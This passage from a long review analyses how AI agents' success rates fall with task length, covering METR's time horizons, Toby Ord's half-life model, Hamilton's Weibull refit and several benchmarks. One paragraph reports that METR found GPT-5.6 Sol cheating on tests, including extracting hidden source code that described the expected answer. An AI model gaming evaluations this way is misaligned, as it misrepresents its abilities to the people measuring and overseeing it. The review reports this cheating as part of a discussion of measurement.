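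Repeated runs also show that tasks of similar length can differ widely in their chance of success, whereas the multiplicative model gives every task of the same length the same chance. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, near GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were a coin toss, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models, with every run having the same result in 83% of model-task pairs, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect from independent runs at the fitted success rates.

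A 50% horizon therefore reflects the share of tasks an agent can do more than its luck on any one of them, and success across tasks can decline with length even if the agent almost always succeeds or almost always fails on each task. This is the strongest evidence in METR's data against reading the fitted curve as the course of a typical run. Ruiqi Zhao has also used repeated runs to estimate the hazard within a single task and to check whether the estimates depend on who supplied the human times.

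Outside software, the link between human time and success can be weaker still. METR (2026) reports that horizons on visual computer tasks, such as using a mouse to operate a program, were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. It also reports that the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, did not predict whether a model could do it, even though price should roughly reflect the hours needed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that horizons at work are much shorter than METR's because the work is messier.

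### Where the measurement stands

METR's tasks are no longer hard enough for the best models. In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. When an agent passes almost every task, there are few failures to fit the regression to, so its estimated horizon depends on a small number of long tasks. People had attempted few of those long tasks under timed conditions.

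The results have also become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages a regression from fitting extreme values (METR, 2026). The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and reported that its time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, which means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success gives a higher survival curve than counting it as a failure, but neither choice shows whether the agent could have done the work honestly.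 The multiplicative model also doesn't account for runs that skip the steps.

METR has since moved towards harder and less tidy tasks. In September, METR (2026) ran what it called a preliminary test of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including training a small language model quickly on a limited budget. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests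 for AI, its staff judged none of the results useful.

Longer tasks could supply the missing part of the curve, where a constant and a falling hazard predict very different success rates. But they are the hardest to time, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising linearly beyond the lengths METR has tested. If difficulty flattened out again on tasks of several days, agents would seem to have a falling hazard there even if each step were as risky as before.

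## Toby Ord's half-life for AI agents

In May 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, drew exponential curves over METR's results and found that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. If so, METR's 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life.

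Ord began by asking what a time horizon means, since an agent that can do an eight-hour task may be unable to do a 16-hour one, even though the longer task looks like two eight-hour tasks in a row. A constant hazard explains this. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing each eight-hour half, it has only a 25% chance of completing both. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks will succeed at 81% of two-hour tasks and 66% of four-hour tasks.

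These are human minutes, so an agent that takes ten minutes on a task that takes a person an hour still has an hour's worth of risk of failure.

### Why the cuts don't matter

The simplest justification for the half-life model is the one behind p^n, that a task consists of many equal subtasks and the agent must get every one right. Ord pointed out that a weaker assumption is enough, namely that the chance of success depends only on the total time the task would take a human, however it is divided.

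An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 89.1% of ten-minute tasks, so its chance of completing six in a row is 0.891^6, or 50%. It succeeds at 79.4% of 20-minute tasks and 98.9% of one-minute tasks, and its chance of completing one 20-minute task followed by forty one-minute tasks is also 50%. If S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, then S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b) for any two lengths a and b, and the exponential is the only falling curve with this property.

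Under METR's log-logistic curve, the chance of success on a long task is not the product of the chances on its parts. With a one-hour horizon and a β of 1, the curve gives 86% for a ten-minute task. Six independent ten-minute tasks would all succeed 40% of the time, against 50% for a single one-hour task. An hour of connected work may be easier than six unrelated pieces, so this is not a flaw in the curve. For example, an agent that has learned its way around a set of files in the first ten minutes does not have to learn it again. Ord's model assumes that such savings are absent, or that growing complications cancel them out.

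### The curve over six agents' results

Kwa and colleagues had plotted each agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths as bars, with the log-logistic curve on top. Ord added a dotted exponential curve to the plots for six agents. He judged that it fitted some agents better than the log-logistic curve and others worse, and about as well overall. Both curves look like an S on these plots because the time axis is logarithmic, so the S shape of the bars is not evidence for one over the other.

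Ord preferred the exponential because it is the simplest survival curve, with one parameter per agent where METR's curve has two. If two curves fit equally well, the simpler one is more plausible. But he compared the fits by eye, reported no measure of fit, called his results "merely suggestive", and asked for a formal comparison with METR's curve. He claimed only that the hazard is roughly constant and that the data did not justify assuming a systematic change. A refit by Fergus Hamilton led him to conclude in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the hazard probably declines.

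The exponential fit reported in METR's paper is not independent support for a constant hazard. Kwa and colleagues write that the decline in success with length is "well-fit by an exponential model", with an R² of about 0.80. They obtained that figure by regressing the success rate, averaged over all models, on the *logarithm* of human time. In such a fit, success drops by the same number of percentage points each time tasks get ten times longer, whereas under a constant hazard it drops by the same proportion for each extra minute.

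Later work has partly supported Ord's preference for fewer parameters. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares several ways of fitting agents' success rates by testing how well each predicts an agent's results on a family of related tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all agents had the lowest error, so giving each agent its own slope added more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian found the same on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy. The shared-slope model, like Ord's, has only one parameter specific to each agent. However, its slope is estimated from the data, whereas Ord's model fixes the shape of the curve in advance, and METR did not test a plain exponential.

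The nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is harder to reconcile with a constant hazard. They estimate GPT-4's 50% horizon at about four minutes. With a half-life of four minutes, GPT-4 would succeed at 71% of two-minute tasks and 0.6% of 30-minute tasks, whereas the flat stretch implies similar success rates on both.

### Horizons at higher success rates

The half-life model gives an agent's horizon at any success rate from its 50% horizon, because, as with p^n, the ratio between two horizons is the same for every agent. If T_p is the horizon at success rate p and T_q the horizon at success rate q, then

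T_p / T_q = ln(p) / ln(q)

The 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (0.223/0.693). As a rough check, three stretches with an 80% chance of success each give a combined chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. The table applies the formula to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
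|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3.1 | 19 minutes |
| 90% | 1/6.6 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | 51 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 5 seconds |
| 99.99% | 1/6,931 | half a second |

Above a 99% success rate, each additional nine divides the horizon by ten. Human time stops being a useful unit in the last row, where the horizon is half a second, because hardly any task takes a person that little time.

METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Ord considered this close to the third his model predicts and within the margin of error. The agreement is weak evidence for the model because both of METR's figures come from one fitted curve, so the comparison tests Ord's formula against METR's formula as much as against data.

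*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous AI systems, gives METR's March 2026 figures for the same model as about 55 and 20 minutes. The ratio is now 0.36, slightly above the predicted 0.32, whereas it was previously below. One likely reason is that METR corrected a regularisation mistake that month that had lowered the 80% horizons of all models.

The ratio is much lower for newer models. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. A constant hazard would put the 80% horizon at 3 hours 50 minutes. Part of the gap comes from errors in the human times. After a rough adjustment for these errors, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17.

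The shape of METR's curve also contributes. It implies near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole fit. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. Unless they come from faulty tasks, such failures are evidence against a constant hazard, because an agent with a 12-hour half-life should fail only about 1% of ten-minute tasks.

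### The wait for each extra nine

Ord combined the ratios with METR's finding that horizons double about every seven months to estimate how long after agents reach 50% success on tasks of a given length they will reach high reliability on them. If the best agent's 50% horizon is one hour today, the best agent's 99% horizon will reach one hour when the 50% horizon has grown 69-fold, to 69 hours. That takes log₂(69), or about 6.1, doublings.

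| Success rate | Doublings needed | Wait if horizons double every 7 months | Wait if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 2.7 | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 6.1 | 43 months | 24 months |
| 99.9% | 9.4 | 66 months | 38 months |

Ord rounded the waits for a seven-month doubling time to one, two, four and six years. Each additional nine after 99% takes another 3.3 doublings, which is about two years at his pace and 13 months at the faster one. The faster pace is a little quicker than the 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues estimated from 2024 models alone.

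The same arithmetic gives the expected progress on a task of fixed length. An agent with a one-hour half-life succeeds at 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. If the half-life doubles every seven months, the success rate rises to 6% after the first doubling, then to 25%, 50%, 71%, 84% and 92%. A benchmark of eight-hour tasks would therefore show almost no progress for the first seven months and then a rapid rise, even though the hazard fell steadily throughout.

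These estimates assume that the horizons at all success rates double equally fast. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon, and METR expects higher success rates to show a similar trend. Nobody has checked this assumption at 99%. There is reason to doubt it even at 80%, because the 50% horizon grew about 13-fold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 while the 80% horizon grew only 3.5-fold. The estimates for the two models come from different versions of METR's suite, and Opus 4.6's 50% horizon rests on a small number of long tasks, so the true gap may be smaller.

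Horizons at different success rates can grow in step without a constant hazard, because any survival curve that stretches without changing shape would produce this pattern. Ord goes further in a version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) on the website of Forethought, a research organisation, arguing that dividing the hazard by k at every length multiplies every horizon by k, whatever the survival curve. He infers that agents' hazard rates have halved every seven months, whether or not they are constant over the length of a task.

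Halving the hazard rate doubles every horizon if the hazard is constant, but not in general. On METR's curve with a β of 1, halving the hazard at every task length triples the 50% horizon but increases the 80% horizon only 2.25-fold. To double every horizon on that curve, the hazard must halve for the shortest tasks but fall by only a third at the old 50% horizon. So if the horizons at all success rates have the same doubling time, the survival curve has kept its shape, but the hazard rate could have fallen by different amounts at different lengths.

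### What a half-life implies about the causes of failure

Ord took the exponential model's fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks, each necessary, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The inference about recovery is the weaker of the two. Suppose one agent makes a mistake every 100 human minutes on average and never repairs any, while another makes one every ten minutes but repairs nine out of ten. Both make a fatal mistake every 100 minutes on average, so both have a half-life of 69 minutes. The shape of the curve cannot distinguish them, because the constant hazard per minute depends only on the mistakes that the agent fails to repair.

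Transcripts are better evidence of whether agents can recover from errors. Kwa and colleagues describe a debugging task in which GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash and never fixed it despite many attempts. On the same task, a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet added code in the wrong place, introduced indentation errors and duplicate methods while trying to move it, and then rewrote the whole file. Some 2024 models could therefore already recover from errors, and recovery had improved between model generations.

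An exponential curve can also arise without any chance events during a run. Suppose an agent lacks the skill for 2% of the kinds of subtask in software work and always succeeds at the rest. If a task is a random draw of n subtasks, the agent can do a share 0.98^n of tasks of that size, or about half of them when n is 34. Its success rate would decay as Ord's model predicts, but it would get the same result every time it repeated a given task. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on most tasks near its horizon fit this mechanism better than a random chance of failure at every step.

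The half-life is the same whether an agent fails by chance or because it lacks skills, but the difference matters to anyone who can run the agent more than once. If failures are random, three attempts at a task with a 50% success rate will include at least one success 87.5% of the time. If they come from missing skills, the second and third attempts add nothing.

### People, and tasks of mixed difficulty

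Ord noticed that human success rates fall more slowly than exponentially as tasks get longer. In METR's plot of its contractors' attempts, people succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded about 25% of the time at three hours, 6% at six and 0.4% at twelve. But their success rate at twelve hours was still above 20%.

If people really hold up better on long tasks, perhaps because they go back and fix their mistakes, current agents have a weakness that a longer half-life would not remove. Ord thought this would be an important result, but he also gave a less interesting explanation. The human plot pools people of different abilities, and a mixture of exponentials falls more slowly over time than a single exponential. For example, if half the contractors had a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half had one of ten hours, the group would succeed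 51% of the time at an hour and a half and 22% at twelve hours, close to what Ord read off the plot. The contractors' pay scheme also complicates the comparison because it encouraged giving up early.

METR fits each agent separately, so differences in ability between agents do not affect the curves. But Ord warned in a footnote that differences between tasks could also make the pooled hazard decline, even if the hazard were constant within every task. A declining hazard in pooled data is therefore not enough to refute his model, which is why Ruiqi Zhao later tested it with repeated runs of the same task. The same problem weakens Ord's own evidence, because METR's tasks differ in difficulty at equal lengths. If the pooled curve were exponential, the hazard within a typical task would have to rise.

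Ord based his analysis on one set of tasks, mostly in software, and left open whether a constant hazard rate would hold for other tasks.

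## A 396-task benchmark in which decay depends on the domain

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested whether task length matters as much in other kinds of work as it does in software. They found that longer tasks were much harder in software but hardly any harder in document processing. They also claim that success falls with length faster than p^n predicts, but most of their figures show it falling more slowly.

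### Tasks and runs

The benchmark has 132 tasks in each of three domains: software engineering, web research and document processing. Each domain has 33 tasks in each of four buckets of estimated human time: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and over 2 hours. One short software task is to fix a list index that is off by one. One document task in the longest bucket is to merge five linked technical specifications and resolve the contradictions between them.

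Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from Llama 3.1 8B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5. Each model attempted every task three times with each of two scaffolds, the programs that pass tool results to the model and prompt it for its next action. One scaffold was a plain loop, and the other added a notepad that was shown to the model at every turn. Of the 23,760 planned runs, 23,392 finished. The notepad did not help any model on tasks over 30 minutes, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's partial credit by 0.14 out of 1. The figures below come from the plain loop.

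Khanal and colleagues define a reliability decay curve as pass^r, the probability that r separate runs of a task all succeed, plotted against the duration bucket. Their main tables instead give single-run success rates and partial credit. Each task has three to six weighted subtasks. For example, in a task involving slow database code, an agent earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a fix that reduces the number of queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. The table gives the average partial credit over all ten models.

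| Domain | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30 min–2 h | Over 2 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

A likely reason for the difference is that the same amount of human time corresponds to different amounts of agent work in different domains. In a pilot study, document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes needed 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same human length needed 15 to 25. An agent with a constant error rate per tool call would therefore have a success rate that falls faster with human task time in software than in document processing. The difference between domains is evidence against using human minutes as a common unit of task length, but it does not refute p^n.

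On tasks over 30 minutes, Llama 3.3 70B passed 12% of software tasks and 68% of web research tasks, while GLM-4.5 Air passed 77% and 50%. If the domains differed only in the number of steps, every model would do worst in the same domain. Accuracy per step must therefore depend on the domain as well as the model.

### Is the decay faster than geometric?

Khanal and colleagues test the multiplicative model by raising an AI's success rate on short tasks to a power and comparing the result with its success rate on longer ones. They assume that medium tasks are twice as long as short ones and that long tasks are four times as long. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short tasks, so its predicted success rate on long ones is 0.758^4, or 33.0%, but it passed 22.2%. Mistral Nemo passed 53.5% of short tasks, so its predicted rate on medium ones is 28.6%, but it passed 12.1%.

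The other models mostly do not follow this pattern. By the same calculation, eight of the ten did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. Mistral Nemo, for example, succeeded on 12.1% of long tasks, against a prediction of 8.2%. The average success rate over the ten models was 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, whereas the formula predicts 34% (0.763^4) from the short-task average. It is fairer to raise each model's rate to the fourth power before averaging, because strong models' rates fall little. This gives 46%, which is closer to the observed rate but still below it.

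The table shows the average of such predictions under two assumptions about length. The third column extends the paper's doubling to the last bucket, and the fourth assumes a constant hazard per human minute. Under the constant-hazard assumption, the formula sets a maximum success rate, because any long task takes at least six times as long as any short one (30 minutes against 5) and any very long task takes at least 24 times as long.

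| Human time | Observed success | Predicted if length doubles with each bucket | Maximum with a constant hazard per human minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 min | 76.3% | 76% | 76% |
| 5–30 min | 59.8% | 62% | 76% |
| 30 min–2 h | 50.5% | 46% | 36% |
| Over 2 h | 52.1% | 29% | 9% |

Only the medium bucket gives the claim any support, and the gap there is two points. When task length is measured in human time, even Qwen3 30B decays more slowly than the formula predicts, since 0.758^6 is 19% and it passed 22.2% of long tasks. Its shortfall under the paper's assumption could also be chance, because the 95% margin of error on its short-task rate puts the prediction between 20% and 51%, and its long-task rate could be between 15% and 30%.

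Khanal and colleagues do not explain the factor of four. It matches their software tasks, where a successful run typically takes 4 to 6 steps on a short task and 15 to 25 on a long one. For document processing, the factor should be closer to 1.5. An agent that passes 80% of short tasks would pass 41% of tasks four times as long, but 72% of tasks one and a half times as long. Applying the software factor to all three domains therefore underpredicts success on document tasks. Mixing tasks of different difficulty also flattens the pooled curve.

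The four average success rates would fit p^n exactly if tasks in the three longer buckets had 1.9, 2.5 and 2.4 times as many steps as short tasks. Without measured step counts, the data cannot show whether success decays faster or slower than geometrically. The very long tasks were not reliably harder than the long ones. Llama 3.3 70B's success rate rose from 37% to 55% between those buckets, which is impossible with a constant per-step accuracy if the very long tasks have more steps.

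### Correlated errors

Khanal and colleagues explain the supposedly faster decay by correlation between errors: an agent that makes one mistake tends to make more. Their appendix shows that positive correlation increases the variance of the number of failed steps, and infers that it lowers the chance of having no failed steps. This inference is wrong. For two steps that each fail with probability ε,

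P(both right) = 1 − 2ε + P(both wrong)

If ε is 10% and the errors in two steps are independent, both steps go wrong 1% of the time and both go right 81% of the time. If the errors cluster so that both steps go wrong 5% of the time, both go right 85% of the time, although the paper's formula gives an upper limit of 79%. Wang and colleagues note that dependence between steps can push the chance of a fully correct run above or below p^n, so correlation alone does not imply faster decay.

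The paper's other evidence for correlation is that more runs fail early when tasks are long. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones, where they made up about three quarters of its failures. But under the multiplicative model, the chance of completing the first subtask does not depend on how much work follows it. A more likely explanation is that the first subtask is harder in very long tasks. Some runs may also have hit a limit, because the scaffold stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens or made the same call three times within six steps.

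### Runs flagged as meltdowns

Khanal and colleagues report that some runs collapse into incoherent tool use, which they call a meltdown. They detect it from the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the calls that went to tool i. Entropy is zero if all five calls use the same tool and 2.32 bits if they use five different ones. The detector flags a meltdown when entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier. By this measure, DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19% of very long runs and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, and no other model exceeded 4% in any bucket. These two models also earned the most partial credit on very long tasks. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that stronger models attempt more ambitious strategies.

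The detector's threshold may be a simpler explanation. Five calls spread over four tools have an entropy of 1.92 bits, while five calls over three tools have at most 1.52. The detector therefore flags any run that uses at least four different tools in five calls after a less varied stretch. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests would be flagged. Repeating the same call over and over, which the paper gives as a typical meltdown, would produce an entropy of zero. Khanal and colleagues set the threshold automatically from 1,590 short runs and have not yet checked it against human-labelled runs. The rates are probably a better measure of varied tool use than of collapse, and are not good evidence of a sudden rise in the hazard.

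### Making the same task longer

A cleaner test would lengthen a task while keeping everything else the same. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* with the HORIZON benchmark. They define a task's length as the fewest useful actions that can complete it, and increase it in two ways. Depth extension inserts steps that the agent cannot skip, such as making a file read-only and confirming the change before making it writable. Breadth extension joins several independent tasks into one. The number of levels comes from the paper's project page, and the success rates pool all levels. The rates for websites and operating systems also pool both of the 2025 models tested, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but those for databases and robot arms cover only GPT-5-mini.

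| Domain | How tasks grow | Levels | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | Breadth | 1–4 | 24% |
| Operating system | Depth | 1–8 | 40% |
| Databases | Depth | 1–8 | 37% |
| Simulated robot arms | Breadth | 1–5 | 42% |

The success rates cannot be used to rank the domains by difficulty, because the levels and the models differ between domains. Wang, Bai and colleagues report that success on website tasks collapsed after very few extensions, while success on operating-system and database tasks held up for longer. They describe the general pattern as a gradual decline followed by a sharp drop, but do not fit a curve.

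On the robot-arm tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and 7% over four increasing lengths, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. If each task at the second length were two independent tasks joined together, GPT-5-mini's success rate there should have been 0.926², or 86%, so the decline is far steeper than the single-task result would suggest. But Claude Sonnet 4 lost between 57% and 73% of its remaining successes at each extension, which is roughly geometric decay with a low p. The fall looks abrupt mainly because it starts from a high success rate.

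Joining tasks adds work that neither task has alone. In one failed plan, the robot tried to grasp a second cube while still holding the first. The model had to write its whole plan before the robot moved, so it could not see and correct mistakes. On the websites, the agent could see the results of its actions, but in one run it read the total of a cancelled order, went to another page without reporting the total, and continued until it reached the 60-step limit.

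The choice of starting tasks also exaggerates the first drop. For websites and operating systems, the researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5-mini had passed in a baseline run. If its true success rate on a task is 80%, passing that run makes it look like 100%, and joining two such tasks reduces success to 64% even if the combination adds no difficulty. It is also not entirely clear which models they ran, because one caption attributes the same results to the older GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

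### Tests that count steps

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, fitted geometric, linear and threshold curves to nine models' results on four families of synthetic tasks with known numbers of steps. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task family, and in the rest success seemed to drop suddenly. This is the best support for p^n among these studies, but it is weakest in the one family where agents chose their own tool calls, which involved following a hidden chain of links. In that family, Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model, succeeded 100% of the time at 2 and 4 steps, 87% at 8 and 13% at 16. A geometric curve through the 8-step result would give 76% at 16. The published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 runs for each, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

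Mittal's projections to longer tasks are unreliable. She gives an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success on an eight-step task, but 0.61^8 is 2%.

*InteractiveWorld* (2026) measures task length by the number of actions in a reference solution, so a failing agent's repeated actions do not add to the length. Eight models attempted 120 tasks in six families, and success fell with length in 45 of the 48 combinations of model and family. This is good evidence that agents fail more often on longer tasks, but it does not show whether the decline is geometric.

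In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) compared success on whole tasks with the product of the success rates on their subtasks. They tested 19 models on simulated web services, using both single subtasks and chains of up to 20. Models passed 93% of single subtasks. They passed 61% of 20-subtask chains, or 74% excluding chains that no model solved. The pass rate on 20-subtask chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the subtask rates.

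One reason is that agents did not have to do every subtask. Each chain required a single final result, few subtasks depended on earlier ones, and the median successful run on a 20-subtask chain took only 14 calls. Multiplying 20 success rates therefore included subtasks that the agent could skip. In the filtered set, 77% of failed runs had brought the simulated service to the correct final state and failed only in delivering the answer. A single accuracy for all steps cannot represent this concentration of failures at one step.

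## Fergus Hamilton's refit with a declining hazard rate

The multiplicative model and Ord's half-life both give an agent the same chance of failing in every unit of a task. In January, Hamilton (2026) dropped that assumption and refitted METR's data with a curve whose hazard rate can fall or rise as tasks get longer. The fitted hazard rate fell for every AI model and for people. Ord accepted the result within two weeks and withdrew his claim that the hazard rate is roughly constant.

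### The Weibull curve

Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for describing how long machine parts and patients last. Its survival curve is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s is the length at which success has fallen to 37% and κ is the curve shape. The hazard rate at length t is

h(t) = (κ/s) × (t/s)^(κ−1)

If κ is 1, the hazard is 1/s at every length and the curve is Ord's exponential. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises with length, as it does for a car part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls with length, as it does in populations where many die in infancy and the survivors live for decades.

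For an agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, a constant hazard means a 1.2% risk of failure per minute at every length. With a κ of 0.6, the risk is 3.6% per minute at one minute, 1.4% at ten minutes, 0.7% at one hour and 0.4% at four hours. Doubling a task's length raises the success rate to the power 2^κ. With a constant hazard, that power is 2. With a κ of 0.6, it is 1.5, so an agent that passes 90% of one-hour tasks passes 85% of two-hour tasks instead of 81%.

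The Weibull, unlike METR's log-logistic curve, allows a constant hazard, so a fitted κ well below 1 is evidence about METR's data rather than a product of the formula.

### κ below 1 for every model

Cancer research motivated Hamilton's refit. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, but it does not get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals evolved better ways of correcting errors. Hamilton wondered whether AI agents suppress errors over long tasks in a similar way.

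Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, with values between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. For METR's human contractors, κ was 0.37. He estimated the margins of error by refitting the curve to many random resamples of the data, and got similar results whether he resampled runs or tasks. He warns that the estimates are shaky for early models, which failed almost everything, and that fitting two correlated parameters to limited data risks overfitting.

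κ showed no trend as models improved. The improvement was in the other parameter, the scale, so the survival curve stretched towards longer tasks and largely kept its shape. Hamilton repeated the analysis on 3 February with METR's newer data and found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus had about the same scale as humans but still had a higher κ.

Hamilton thinks that agents that get through the early part of a task are less likely to fail later, and that people are much better at this than agents. He suggests training agents to reduce their hazard as a task goes on, because making models bigger seems to lower the error rate without changing κ.

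The data support only part of this. Hamilton's survival curve, like any fitted to passes and fails, compares short tasks with long ones. A κ of 0.6 means that long tasks are less risky than the same number of minutes spent on short ones. Ruiqi Zhao later used repeated runs to test whether it also applies to a single task. Hamilton writes of "task time/difficulty" because the two are too closely correlated in METR's data for him to separate.

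The human figure is even harder to interpret. Suppose a person and an agent both have a 50% horizon of one hour, with κ at 0.37 for the person and 0.6 for the agent. The person would succeed on 22% of eight-hour tasks and the agent on 9%, but on five-minute tasks the person would succeed only 76% of the time and the agent 86%. When skilled professionals fail a quarter of five-minute tasks, it seems more likely to reflect people sometimes giving up, which METR's pay scheme encouraged, than superior error correction. The human data also pool contractors of different abilities, which lowers κ by itself.

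Hamilton then compared the Weibull with METR's log-logistic curve using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters per model, so the penalty is the same. The Weibull scored better for seven models and the log-logistic for seven, and a joint analysis of all the models slightly favoured the log-logistic. The near tie does not support a constant hazard, because METR's curve does not have one either.

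### Ord's retraction

Ord published his retraction on 4 February 2026. He changed his mind because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since the exponential is a special case of the Weibull and the Weibull therefore always fits at least as well. He put the typical κ at about 0.6, the bottom of the range Hamilton gives for leading models.

The fourteen values below 1 are weaker evidence than fourteen independent results would be, because the models all attempted largely the same tasks, with the same human times attached. Errors in those times, broken tasks and large differences in difficulty would flatten the curve for all the models at once.

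If κ is below 1, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. Ord pointed out that a low κ is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. For a given 50% horizon, it helps on very long tasks and hurts on short tasks where an agent needs to be reliable.

### Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, shows the problem with a constant hazard most clearly. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives its 50% horizon on the older suite as 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to METR's announcement, which the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reproduces. With a constant hazard and that half-life, its 80% horizon should be 93 minutes, and it should pass 94% of 27-minute tasks.

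A constant hazard rate fits the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max just as poorly, because it implies that the agent with the longer half-life must do better at every task length. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 173 minutes, well short of Opus 4.5's 289, but its 80% horizon of 32 minutes was slightly longer than Opus 4.5's.

Several things make this evidence weaker than the raw numbers suggest:

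- Because both horizons come from one fitted curve, doing better on very long tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon.
- METR published the figures before it corrected its regularisation mistake, which had widened the gap between strong models' two horizons.
- The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the bottom of that range, a constant hazard would give an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which is not far from 27.

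A commenter on the LessWrong post noticed that Opus 4.5 passed about a quarter of the tasks of two to four hours and about half of those of four to 16 hours. Neither a constant nor a declining hazard can make the success rate rise with task length, because every survival curve falls. The likeliest explanation is that the two groups contain different kinds of work, since the tasks of two to four hours were mostly about cybersecurity. So although Opus 4.5's results are good evidence against a constant hazard across METR's tasks, they do little to show that its risk of failure falls as it works.

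Hamilton's direct fit gave Opus 4.5 about the same κ as other AI models. Ord had expected a κ close to the human one, which was reasonable because a Weibull curve through the model's two published horizons has a κ of 0.48. He was puzzled by the result and suggested that the data for any one model may be too noisy. METR later found that curves with a shared slope predict unseen tasks best, which supports his suggestion because it implies that much of the apparent difference in slope between models is noise.

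### Jonas Moss and the 80% horizon

If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, "80% success" has two possible meanings. In February 2026, Jonas Moss argued in the LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR had used the wrong one and had overstated 80% horizons about tenfold.

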